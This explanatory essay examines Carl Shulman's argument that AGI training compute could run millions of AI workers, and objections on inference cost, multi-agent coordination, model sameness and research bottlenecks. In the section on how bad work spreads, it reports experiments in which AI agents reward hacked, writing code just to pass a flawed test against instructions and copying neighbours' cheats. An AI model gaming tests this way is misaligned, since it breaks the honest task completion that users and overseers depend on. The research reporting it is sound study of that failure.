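# Carl Shulman's argument that training compute could run millions of AGI workers, and the objections to it

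## What did Shulman argue, and how many workers does the arithmetic give?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that can do the work a skilled person does at a computer. Carl Shulman, who in 2023 advised the funder Open Philanthropy and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is known for arguing that creating an AGI would take so many computer chips that the same chips could run tens or hundreds of millions of copies as soon as it was finished. Shulman expected this workforce to speed up AI research first and the rest of industry later. Critics doubt that so many copies could work together well. They also point out that research has steps that extra workers can't speed up, and that the physical world limits what software can do.

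The argument rests on the difference between training a model and running it. A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, chips pass huge amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text slightly better. Running the model means using the trained parameters to produce new text, one token at a time (a token is a little less than a word on average). Engineers measure both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). After training the model once, the developer can run as many copies as the chips allow, each on its own task.

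### The argument in the 2023 interview

Shulman made the argument in a June 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, though he had worked on related ideas since at least a 2010 talk with Anders Sandberg. He argued that training compute, the total FLOP used to create a model, is vastly larger than what one copy needs to do a year's work, and that the chips are still available when training ends. Each copy of an AGI can, by definition, do a skilled worker's job. A large workforce is therefore available as soon as the model is trained, because software can be copied freely, without recruiting or educating anyone.

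The number of workers depends on the size of the training run. Shulman had in mind one costing hundreds of billions of dollars, thousands of times the $50 million to $100 million that Patel quoted for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Shulman said such a run implies enough compute for "tens of millions, hundreds of millions of human scale minds". He did not show the calculation, but a rough version is that $300 billion buys ten million chips at $30,000 each, enough for ten million minds if each chip can run one human-scale mind. Shulman thought the minds would probably be smaller than human scale, because an AI with far more education than any person could match human performance with less compute, so the same chips could run more of them.

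Elsewhere in the interview, Shulman estimated the AIs' output rather than their number. He said existing factories could make tens of millions of advanced GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) every year. A GPU running software as efficient as a human brain could work 168 hours a week, about four times a normal working week, with the skill and focus of the best people in its field. He estimated that each GPU could therefore do the work of 40 existing workers, maybe more. The longer hours account for a factor of four, which leaves a factor of ten for skill and focus. The factor of ten is a judgment about how much more the best people produce than ordinary colleagues, and isn't based on facts about chips. Without it, the number of worker-equivalents (the amount of running AI that does as much work as one person in the same time) falls tenfold.

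Patel asked whether Shulman really expected a million copies of one researcher to think about the same problem. Shulman called the population a "lower bound model". A developer with that much compute would use part of it to run larger, more capable models on the hardest work, and leave easy tasks to models perhaps a hundredth of the size. Identical copies are only one way to use the chips, so the best way must achieve at least as much. The bound applies to the total amount of work, and the actual number of copies could well be smaller.

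Shulman argued that by the time an AI system matched people in every respect, the world would already be "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion", meaning an acceleration of AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI. He said the explosion begins when AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 or 100 percent, even if it takes thousands of calls to a weak model to equal one person. His remark about hundreds of millions of minds describes a late stage, when software is approaching the limits of its efficiency. It is therefore not a forecast for the first AI that can do useful research, and perhaps not for the first AGI either. A common paraphrase omits the earlier stages, so that there is no AGI one day and a hundred million researchers the next.

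### Dividing training by running

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, had published an explicit calculation the year before in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He took the inputs from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the compute needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. If training takes 10^30 FLOP and one copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, the training compute could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could equally run about 300 million copies for a year each. If training took four months, the same chips could do that much computing every four months, which is enough to run about a billion copies at once.

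Both inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and with that estimate, the compute from the same training run would support only 30 million copy-years. But Cotra's central estimate for training compute was far above 10^30 FLOP, and Cold Takes notes that using the central estimates for both inputs would make the total larger.

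The ratio is large because of the sheer amount of text in training, and a short derivation shows this. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on one token takes about 6: the same 2 to make a prediction, and roughly 4 more to work out how each parameter should change. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, T the length of training in seconds, and s the number of tokens per second that one copy produces. During training the chips perform 6 × N × D ÷ T FLOP/s. One copy needs 2 × N × s. So:

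copies = (6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N × s) = 3 × D ÷ (T × s)

Model size cancels out of the calculation, because a model ten times as big takes ten times as much compute to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also took ten times as many chips. The number of workers therefore depends on how much text the training run processed compared with how much one copy produces over the same period.

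Developers of leading models rarely publish how much data they train on, so a present-day example has to rely on outside guesses. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and were trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in total. If training lasts four months, about 10.5 million seconds, and each copy produces ten tokens a second, slightly faster than common estimates of human thought, the formula gives about 770,000 copies. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built on Shulman's work, used the same reasoning and speed to estimate about 300,000 copies of GPT-4.

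These numbers are far below Shulman's. Larger training runs close part of the gap, but the number of copies grows more slowly than the runs do. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the central problem as how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. According to the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the standard recipe increases both by the same factor. A training run 100 times as large then uses ten times the data, and its compute can run ten times as many copies.

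Scaling the Opus example up to Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP multiplies its compute by about 14,000 and its copies by about 120, to some 90 million, which is within Shulman's range. Training at that scale would require about three quadrillion tokens, roughly ten times the indexed web on Ord's figures. Developers could avoid needing so many tokens by putting more compute into reinforcement learning, where the model practises on tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Reinforcement learning adds training compute without enlarging the model, so the number of copies the chips can run afterwards rises in proportion to training compute.

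The number of copies also depends on how fast each one runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it, based on cluster sizes projected for about 2027, and that each could work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A copy that works ten times as fast uses ten times as much compute each second, so the compute that runs the 770,000 copies in the example could instead run 77,000 faster ones that do the same total work. If speed translates fully into work, Amodei's millions of instances equal tens or hundreds of millions of workers, which matches Shulman's figure.

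The formula probably overstates the count somewhat, because it assumes that chips perform as many useful operations per second when running a model as when training it. They usually perform fewer when running it, since a chip that produces text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If chips are a third as efficient at running the model as at training it, they can run only a third as many copies as the formula gives.

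### Counting the workers that existing chips could supply

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that one copy, producing text at about the speed of thought, equals one worker. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI tried to calculate how many workers OpenAI's GPT-5 was equivalent to. It estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day and divided by the number of tokens in a person's working day.

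Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token total in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) for running models, which could perform around 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, this comes to between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second used ChatGPT's traffic of some 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers who connect to the model directly, this comes to about 20 trillion tokens. The combined median was 19 trillion.

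The other half of the calculation, how many tokens equal a day of human work, is less certain. If people think at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day contains about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may not be equivalent to a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks and measures how long people need for the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the number of workers drops to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million worker-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

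An interval that wide is consistent with nearly every position in the debate. The estimate also covers only tasks that AI could already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because most jobs include work that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of compute. Shulman instead assumes a system without such gaps.

Dividing the same 10^25 FLOP a day by 10^15 FLOP/s, a common estimate for the human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the two figures differ by a factor of 70.) Karnofsky's calculation uses this brain-based method. If GPT-5 is representative, this method underestimates the number of workers for tasks a model can do, because a model can do an hour of a programmer's work with much less computation than a brain performs in an hour.

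The number of chips has grown since then. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. If the number of worker-equivalents grew at the same rate and nothing else changed, it would rise from 7 million in autumn 2025 to about 20 million a year later. But something else may well have changed, most likely the amount of reasoning that models do before they answer.

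### If the first AGI needs a great deal of thinking time

Since late 2024 developers have made models more capable partly by letting them produce long chains of reasoning for each task. Ord's essay for Forethought explains how this can reduce the number of copies a developer can run. A developer that gets its gains from a bigger training run also ends up with more chips, so the number of copies does not fall. A developer that gets them by using 100 times as much running compute per task can serve only 1 percent as many copies on the same chips. Model size cancels out of the formula but thinking time does not, because a copy that needs 100 times as many tokens to finish a day's work counts as only a hundredth of a worker.

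Ord adds that earlier trends suggested the first human-level systems would cost much less than human labour, so a developer could run them at a profit and use the proceeds to rent more chips. But each tenfold increase in thinking time may raise the cost of using them by up to ten times, and the first AGI could cost more than the people it matches. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 did an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, against a wage of $50 to $100. A hundredfold increase in cost would make that $100 to $1,000.

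One reply is that running costs fall. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, observed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that about a year after GPT-4's release Google had a better model at roughly a tenth of the price. At that pace, two years would cancel a hundredfold increase in running costs, though a single pair of products is weak evidence of a trend. Ord also describes a way to make expensive reasoning cheap, which is to train a new model to give directly the answers that the old one reached after long reasoning, then repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in this way, with search in place of long reasoning. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185, when the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Ord says it is not at all clear whether language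 models can improve as much by this method. Both replies concern how long the expensive period lasts, and neither shows that it will not happen. Shulman's own figure does not depend on avoiding that period, because it assumes software near the limits of efficiency.

The other reply is that a developer now owns far more chips than one training run needs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Taken alone, this weakens the original argument, because at Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, 10^26 FLOP is enough for about 30,000 copy-years instead of 300 million. But the chips that OpenAI used only to run models in late 2025 could, on Epoch AI's estimate, perform 10^26 operations in ten days. Its whole stock, including the chips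 for training and experiments, could have run nearly 30 million copies of the Opus-sized model in the example above, at ten tokens a second each.

So a single company could already run tens of millions of copies, although this would take its whole fleet of chips and the models are not yet AGI. If an AGI of that size needed 100 times the thinking time, the fleet would still supply about 300,000 worker-equivalents. That is tiny compared with the world's workforce, but it is 30 times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts as employees of all the frontier AI companies. Even after accounting for Ord's objection, then, the workforce would be large for AI research.

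A developer could not simply use its whole fleet to run AGI workers, because the chips already have other work. Epoch AI estimates that about 44 percent of OpenAI's chips ran models, mostly for customers, while the rest went to training and experiments. Shulman expected chips to go to their most valuable use. He told Patel that a GPU costing tens of thousands of dollars would pay for itself within weeks if it did work worth $100 an hour. That holds only if one GPU can do the work of at least one skilled person, which long thinking times put in doubt. Developers can also buy more computing, as far as supplies of chips and power allow. Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, according to You, against $433 million in all of 2023. Chips are harder to divert from training than from customers, since every chip used to run copies of the current model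 delays a better one. Shulman himself expected developers to put some of their compute into larger models rather than more copies.

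## Can millions of copies work together?

A million copies do a million workers' worth of research only if each new copy adds about as much as the one before. Each new copy may add less because workers on a shared project have to keep each other informed, and the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of workers. It may also add less because copies of one model have the same gaps in what they can do, which even perfect communication wouldn't fill.

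### The cost of communication

Among n workers, there are n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might need to talk, which is about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 workers and about 500 billion for a million. Large organisations avoid most of these conversations by splitting up the work and appointing managers. If each manager has ten subordinates, a million workers need about 111,000 managers in six layers, with about 1.1 million reporting lines. But managers pass on summaries, so details that matter elsewhere in the project get lost, and a mistake in one part affects everyone who builds on it.

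In the mix of large and small models that Shulman described to Patel, the large ones would also act as managers. Another advantage is that copies start with the same knowledge, and once a developer has trained a new skill into the model, every copy can have it. But what a copy learns during its own task exists only in the text it is working on, and the others don't have it until they receive a message or a training update.

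### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams of agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as web search and decides what to do next based on the results. The study tested 260 configurations, covering six sets of tasks and models from three companies. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so it couldn't do better just by using more computation.

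The results depended on whether the work could be divided. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63 percent, compared with 35 percent for single agents. One agent could read a company's official filings while others looked at the news and its operations. In planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than the single agent. Making an object there means looking up the recipe, moving the materials and then crafting, which left extra agents with almost nothing useful to do. On real software bugs, teams did 2 to 15 percent worse. The average effect of using a team across all the tasks was close to zero.

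Teams also used much of their budget on communication. Kim and colleagues found that total turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, rose with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. Extended to a million agents, their formula gives about 60,000 turns per agent, against seven for an agent working alone. The formula comes from teams of a few agents with at most one coordinator. No developer would organise a million agents that way, but the extrapolation does show that a small team's way of working can't simply be scaled up.

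The equal budgets make the comparison fair but a poor test of Shulman's claim. An average of 4,800 tokens per trial leaves each agent little to think with when several share it. Shulman's extra workers would come with extra compute, so his argument depends more on whether a team with a larger budget achieves more.

Copies can work together on tasks that divide easily. In 2025 Anthropic built a research assistant in which Claude Opus 4 assigned searches to copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, this team did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. In one example from Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and succeeded,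 while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent about four times as many, so the team used almost four times the single agent's tokens to not quite double its score. The Decoder also reports that token use accounted for about 80 percent of the differences in performance. A team is therefore largely a way to apply more compute to one problem, which is what a developer with millions of copies needs.

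Other systems gained much less. Mert Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), collected records of more than 1,600 runs from seven popular frameworks for agent teams and found that the gains were often minimal. In one count given in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, about 42 percent of failures came from flaws in the design, such as unclear roles, and 37 percent came from breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting assumptions. The rest were failures to check the work or to stop at the right time. Developers can correct bad designs, although Cemri's group found that rewording the instructions was usually not enough.

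### Larger teams

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of up to 80 agents. In one test, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, with a shared forum and no assigned roles. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its flaws were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code both groups searched, they were about equally efficient. Agents searching for flaws barely depend on each other, so coordination could do little to help or hurt.

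The work of building a single program is harder to divide among agents. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Teams of 80 agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files as each other and still got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

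That is a weak test of Shulman's proposal, since he had larger models in mind as managers and the chief executive was the same model as its staff. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in a web-search task, and teams with strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers under a strong one. If that holds more widely, a few large managers can't make up for a workforce of small models.

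The best team size in these experiments was also small. When Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), named after Fred Brooks's 1975 book on why adding programmers can delay a project, reports that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and then rose. Token use reflects how much compute the agents need, and a developer with chips to spare might accept the increase.

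Groups can also lose information that one of their members has. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 percent. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 3,211 failed runs. Many errors appeared only after agents had seen each other's answers, and groups dropped correct minority answers. The paper covers only failed runs, so its figures don't show how common this is.

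### How bad work spreads

Agents can also pick up bad methods from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test, a form of reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading). In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds.

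The network figures alone don't prove that neighbours caused the cheating, but smaller controlled experiments support that explanation. With the same model, adding one accepted cheat to the record that agents could read raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than review and held cheating in the networks to 12 percent.

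Every problem had a test that agents could pass only by cheating. Even so, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, never cheated. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the model, and a million copies of one model would all share its tendency to cheat or not.

### The problem of sameness

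Patel raised a version of this worry with Shulman. A million people working on a problem will include hundreds of extraordinarily talented people, which may be why large groups make progress. Copies all have the same ability, so if one isn't a genius, none of them are. Shulman replied that adding people and investment had produced results before, as in solar power. But the people in those examples differed from each other, so the examples don't answer the objection. His better reply was that a full AGI should be compared with the best human performers. The developer would then be copying a genius, and the workforce would have far more top talent than any human field.

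However, even a million copies of a genius would tend to have the same hunches, which can make repeated attempts less useful. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success. If 100 attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. But if the copies share a blind spot that rules out the solution, the chance is zero no matter how many try.

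Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose a model has no chance of solving 90 percent of the problems in a set, and a 10 percent chance per try of solving each of the others. Its average success rate is again 1 percent, but 100 tries at each problem would solve only about 10 percent of the problems, and a million tries would solve no more.

Repeated attempts also help only if there is some way to recognise a success. Shulman mentioned having a model produce many answers and taking a majority vote. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, but if only 1 percent of the copies find it, it will probably lose. A computer-checked proof or a reliable test of a program can identify a success even when it is rare. There may be no such test for judging which research direction is promising.

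There is some evidence that models repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, so using models from several companies may not add much variety.

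Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains even against this stricter comparison. We can't tell whether that amount is unusual without comparing it with human answers.

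The agents in Anthropic's tests also made similar choices. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When another group could build anything impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and tasks.

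Developers can also create variety on purpose by changing the prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably made answers more diverse. The copies still have the same weights. Training copies for different specialities goes further, but it loses some of the benefits of identical copies. Training a model on one task can weaken it at others, so an update that helps the copies working on chemistry might harm those working on programming, and the developer would have to maintain many models instead of one. Variety also doesn't guarantee better results. When Kim and colleagues mixed different models in a team, teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the strong model, while mixed teams without a coordinator did 2 points better.

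### From hundreds of agents to millions

The largest team in these experiments had 256 agents, and a million is about 4,000 times as many. The output lost to communication at that scale would depend on the work. A million agents could search separate pieces of software for flaws with hardly any coordination, as long as there was enough software to search, but writing one program together would require an organisation that nobody has tested. Growth models represent the lost output as a discount on parallel work.

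Results from current teams of AI agents may also soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams relied on elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will train future models to cooperate. Anthropic's newer models have already coordinated better than its older ones, although the company warns that coordination does not come automatically with intelligence. An AGI that can do a skilled worker's job should be able to work with colleagues at least as well as people do. That would make large organisations of AGIs possible, though they might lose time to coordination, as human organisations do.

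Small experiments also can't reliably detect shared blind spots. If 100 copies all fail at a problem, the success rate is probably below 3 percent, but it may not be zero. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million independent tries would produce about 100 successes. If the copies share a blind spot, they would produce none. A test with 100 agents would usually show no successes in either case.

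## How much faster would research go with millions of workers?

The speed of research depends on the difficulty of the work as well as the number of workers. Discoveries usually get harder as a field advances, so even a growing workforce may only keep progress steady. Shulman's case for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on whether the workforce can grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

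### Why each doubling might come sooner

Shulman's main evidence, which he described to Patel, came from computer chips. He cited *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by Bloom and colleagues covering a period in which the computing power a dollar buys rose a millionfold, or about 20 doublings. The research labour behind those improvements rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. To keep the same pace, the industry needed roughly 16 percent more labour for each doubling of computing power than for the one before.

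In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites the same figures as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because they show research becoming less productive. Shulman agreed that it had. But if AIs do the research, doubling computing power can also double the workforce, which it doesn't do when the researchers are human, and the next doubling needs only 16 percent more work. Thorstad points out that even a small increase in difficulty adds up over many rounds, and that AI researchers would face it too. The difficulty also accumulates in Shulman's calculation, but the workforce grows faster.

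Shulman expected the effect to be strongest in software, because a better method works at once on every chip a developer already owns, while a better chip design helps only with chips made later. He guessed that each doubling of software efficiency takes 25 to 35 percent more effort than the last. If it takes 30 percent more and the workforce doubles each time, each doubling takes 65 percent as long as the one before (1.3 ÷ 2). Shulman put the current doubling time at eight months, so successive doublings would take 8, 5.2 and 3.4 months. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 23 months. Shulman expected the doublings to stop when no better software was possible on the available hardware.

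Progress accelerates in this way only if each doubling needs less than twice the effort of the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which each doubling takes three times as many research papers as the one before. Even with twice as many AIs writing papers each time, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing.

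The calculation also assumes that research needs only labour. Shulman conceded that any other necessary input would eventually become a bottleneck.

### Steps that extra workers can't hurry

In 2010 Shulman himself doubted how much a larger workforce could do. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises a talk he and Sandberg gave together. They pointed out that computer hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. One explanation was that AI research depends on steps that have to be done in order. Important insights are rare, and researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. So 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

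Shulman and Sandberg considered how much spare hardware there would be when human-level AI arrived. If hardware was the main obstacle, the first such AI would appear as soon as someone could afford a computer big enough to run it. Few chips would be left for extra copies, and progress could then speed up only as fast as people built more hardware. If software was the main obstacle, hardware would keep improving for years while researchers looked for the right methods. The first human-level AI would then arrive with a large surplus of chips, called a hardware overhang, which could immediately run many copies of it, or faster or larger versions. They concluded that an early breakthrough would lead to gradual acceleration and a late one to an explosion. The published version, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), starts from other writers' argument that cheap hardware would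 bring human-level AI before 2060.

Shulman argued in 2023 that even if AGI comes early, there will likely be spare compute to run many copies, because training a model takes so much more compute than running one copy. But more chips don't remove the research steps that have to happen one after another. If those steps keep 10,000 people from doing ten years' research in one year, they also limit a million copies working at human speed.

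If 5 percent of the time a project takes goes on steps that nobody can hurry, no number of extra workers can make the project go more than 20 times as fast. If they make the other 95 percent go k times as fast, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ k) times as fast. That is about 17 times when k is 100 and just under 20 when k is a million. Thorstad uses the same reasoning for a process of which nine-tenths can go faster, where the limit is ten times.

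The 5 percent is only an illustration, and researchers might find ways to reorganise their work so that less of it has to wait. Serial steps rule out a millionfold speed-up, but even a 20-fold speed-up would fit ten years of research into six months.

Some of these steps are slow only because people do them. Patel suggested that a few exceptional researchers, such as OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, might limit the speed of progress no matter how much of the other work AI did. Shulman saw a lot of truth in this and said that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the benefit comes only with full AGI. An AGI that could do those researchers' jobs would remove this bottleneck, but it would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

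Shulman was more confident in 2023 than he had been in 2010 that a large workforce would speed up research. He told Patel that the size of the research effort had predicted progress well across many fields and long periods. He thought the evidence didn't favour the view that time matters more than the number of people. But the workforces in those fields grew over years or decades, so we can't infer much from them about a workforce that grows a thousandfold almost at once.

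He also argued that AIs can think faster. If the human research community could solve a set of problems in 100 years, a similar number of AIs thinking 100 times as fast might do it in one. The speedup applies to the time researchers spend thinking, writing code and reading each other's results, but not to training runs, whose length depends on the chips, or to chip manufacturing and laboratory work. An AI thinking at 100 times human speed would have nearly six years of thinking time during a three-week training run.

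### How much a larger workforce adds

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built a model that allows for both the losses from parallel work and the need for experiments, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). At any given level of difficulty, the speed of software progress is proportional to:

(workers^λ × thinking speed)^α × experiment compute^(1 − α)

The exponent λ covers the losses from working in parallel, including communication costs and copies having the same ideas. If λ were 1, doubling the number of workers would help as much as doubling their speed. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. They set the exponent α, the share of progress due to thinking rather than experiments, at 0.5.

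With these values, 30 times as many workers make research 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3). Making the same workers think 30 times as fast makes research 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). Doing both multiplies the total amount of thinking by 900 but the speed of research by only 15. Going from 1,000 researchers to a million, at the same thinking speed, makes research about 8 times as fast.

The formula also suggests that a developer should run fewer, faster copies. On the same compute, a tenth as many copies, each running ten times as fast, would make research go about 1.6 times as fast. Running more copies can also take chips away from experiments. Halving experiment compute slows progress by 29 percent, so the extra workers have to make up for that loss before they speed up research overall.

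Besides the formula, Davidson and Houlden drew on a survey in which five AI researchers considered a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast. The researchers' estimates of the speed-up in AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. For the speed-up in software progress, Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They chose cautious values partly because weaker AIs will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

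Whether progress keeps accelerating after that first jump depends on how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Their median estimate is 1.2, which means that each software doubling takes about 78 percent more effort than the last, compared with Shulman's 30 percent. Under the formula, doubling the workforce less than doubles the speed of research, so each software doubling takes (1.78 ÷ 2)^0.3, or about 97 percent, as long as the one before. On Shulman's numbers, it takes 65 percent as long. Using his 30 percent in the same formula gives 88 percent, so most of the difference comes from the losses in parallel work and the fixed supply of experiments, which his calculation leaves out.

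The figure of 1.2 is very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They raised it to 4 because better training methods make models more capable as well as reduce the compute they need, and developers also improve models after the main training run. They then cut it to 1.2 because experiment compute would stop growing, the hardware would stay the same size and software would get closer to its limits. Progress slows down if the figure is below 1, and each of their five adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

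They ran simulations over the whole range of values, with compute held constant. In these simulations, better software alone had about a 60 percent chance of packing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of packing in more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, including the gains from adding chips. For comparison, about three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

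The initial jump accounts for much of this result. At a steady eight times the recent pace, one year would bring eight years of software progress. Because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, that equals four years of overall progress. They warn that "guesswork and subjective judgement" strongly affect the results, and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

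### Can more thinking replace experiments?

In this formula, extra thinking keeps speeding up research even if the number of experiments never increases. That assumption matters more as the workforce grows. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1 in this formula. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments limits how fast research can go. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs, unlimited thinking could at most double the effective amount of research.

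Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years, so if compute can easily replace researchers, the companies should have bought much more of it per employee. They did, and the estimate was 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily.

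But AI models also grew, so near-full-size experiments needed far more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate based on how many of these experiments a company could run. This time the elasticity was about zero, which means that more thinking cannot make up for fewer experiments. In their model, an intelligence explosion from software alone is plausible with the first result and implausible with the second.

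The data aren't enough to tell which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for most companies' research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, so the number of near-full-size experiments never changes in their data. If the true ratio changed much over the years, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly.

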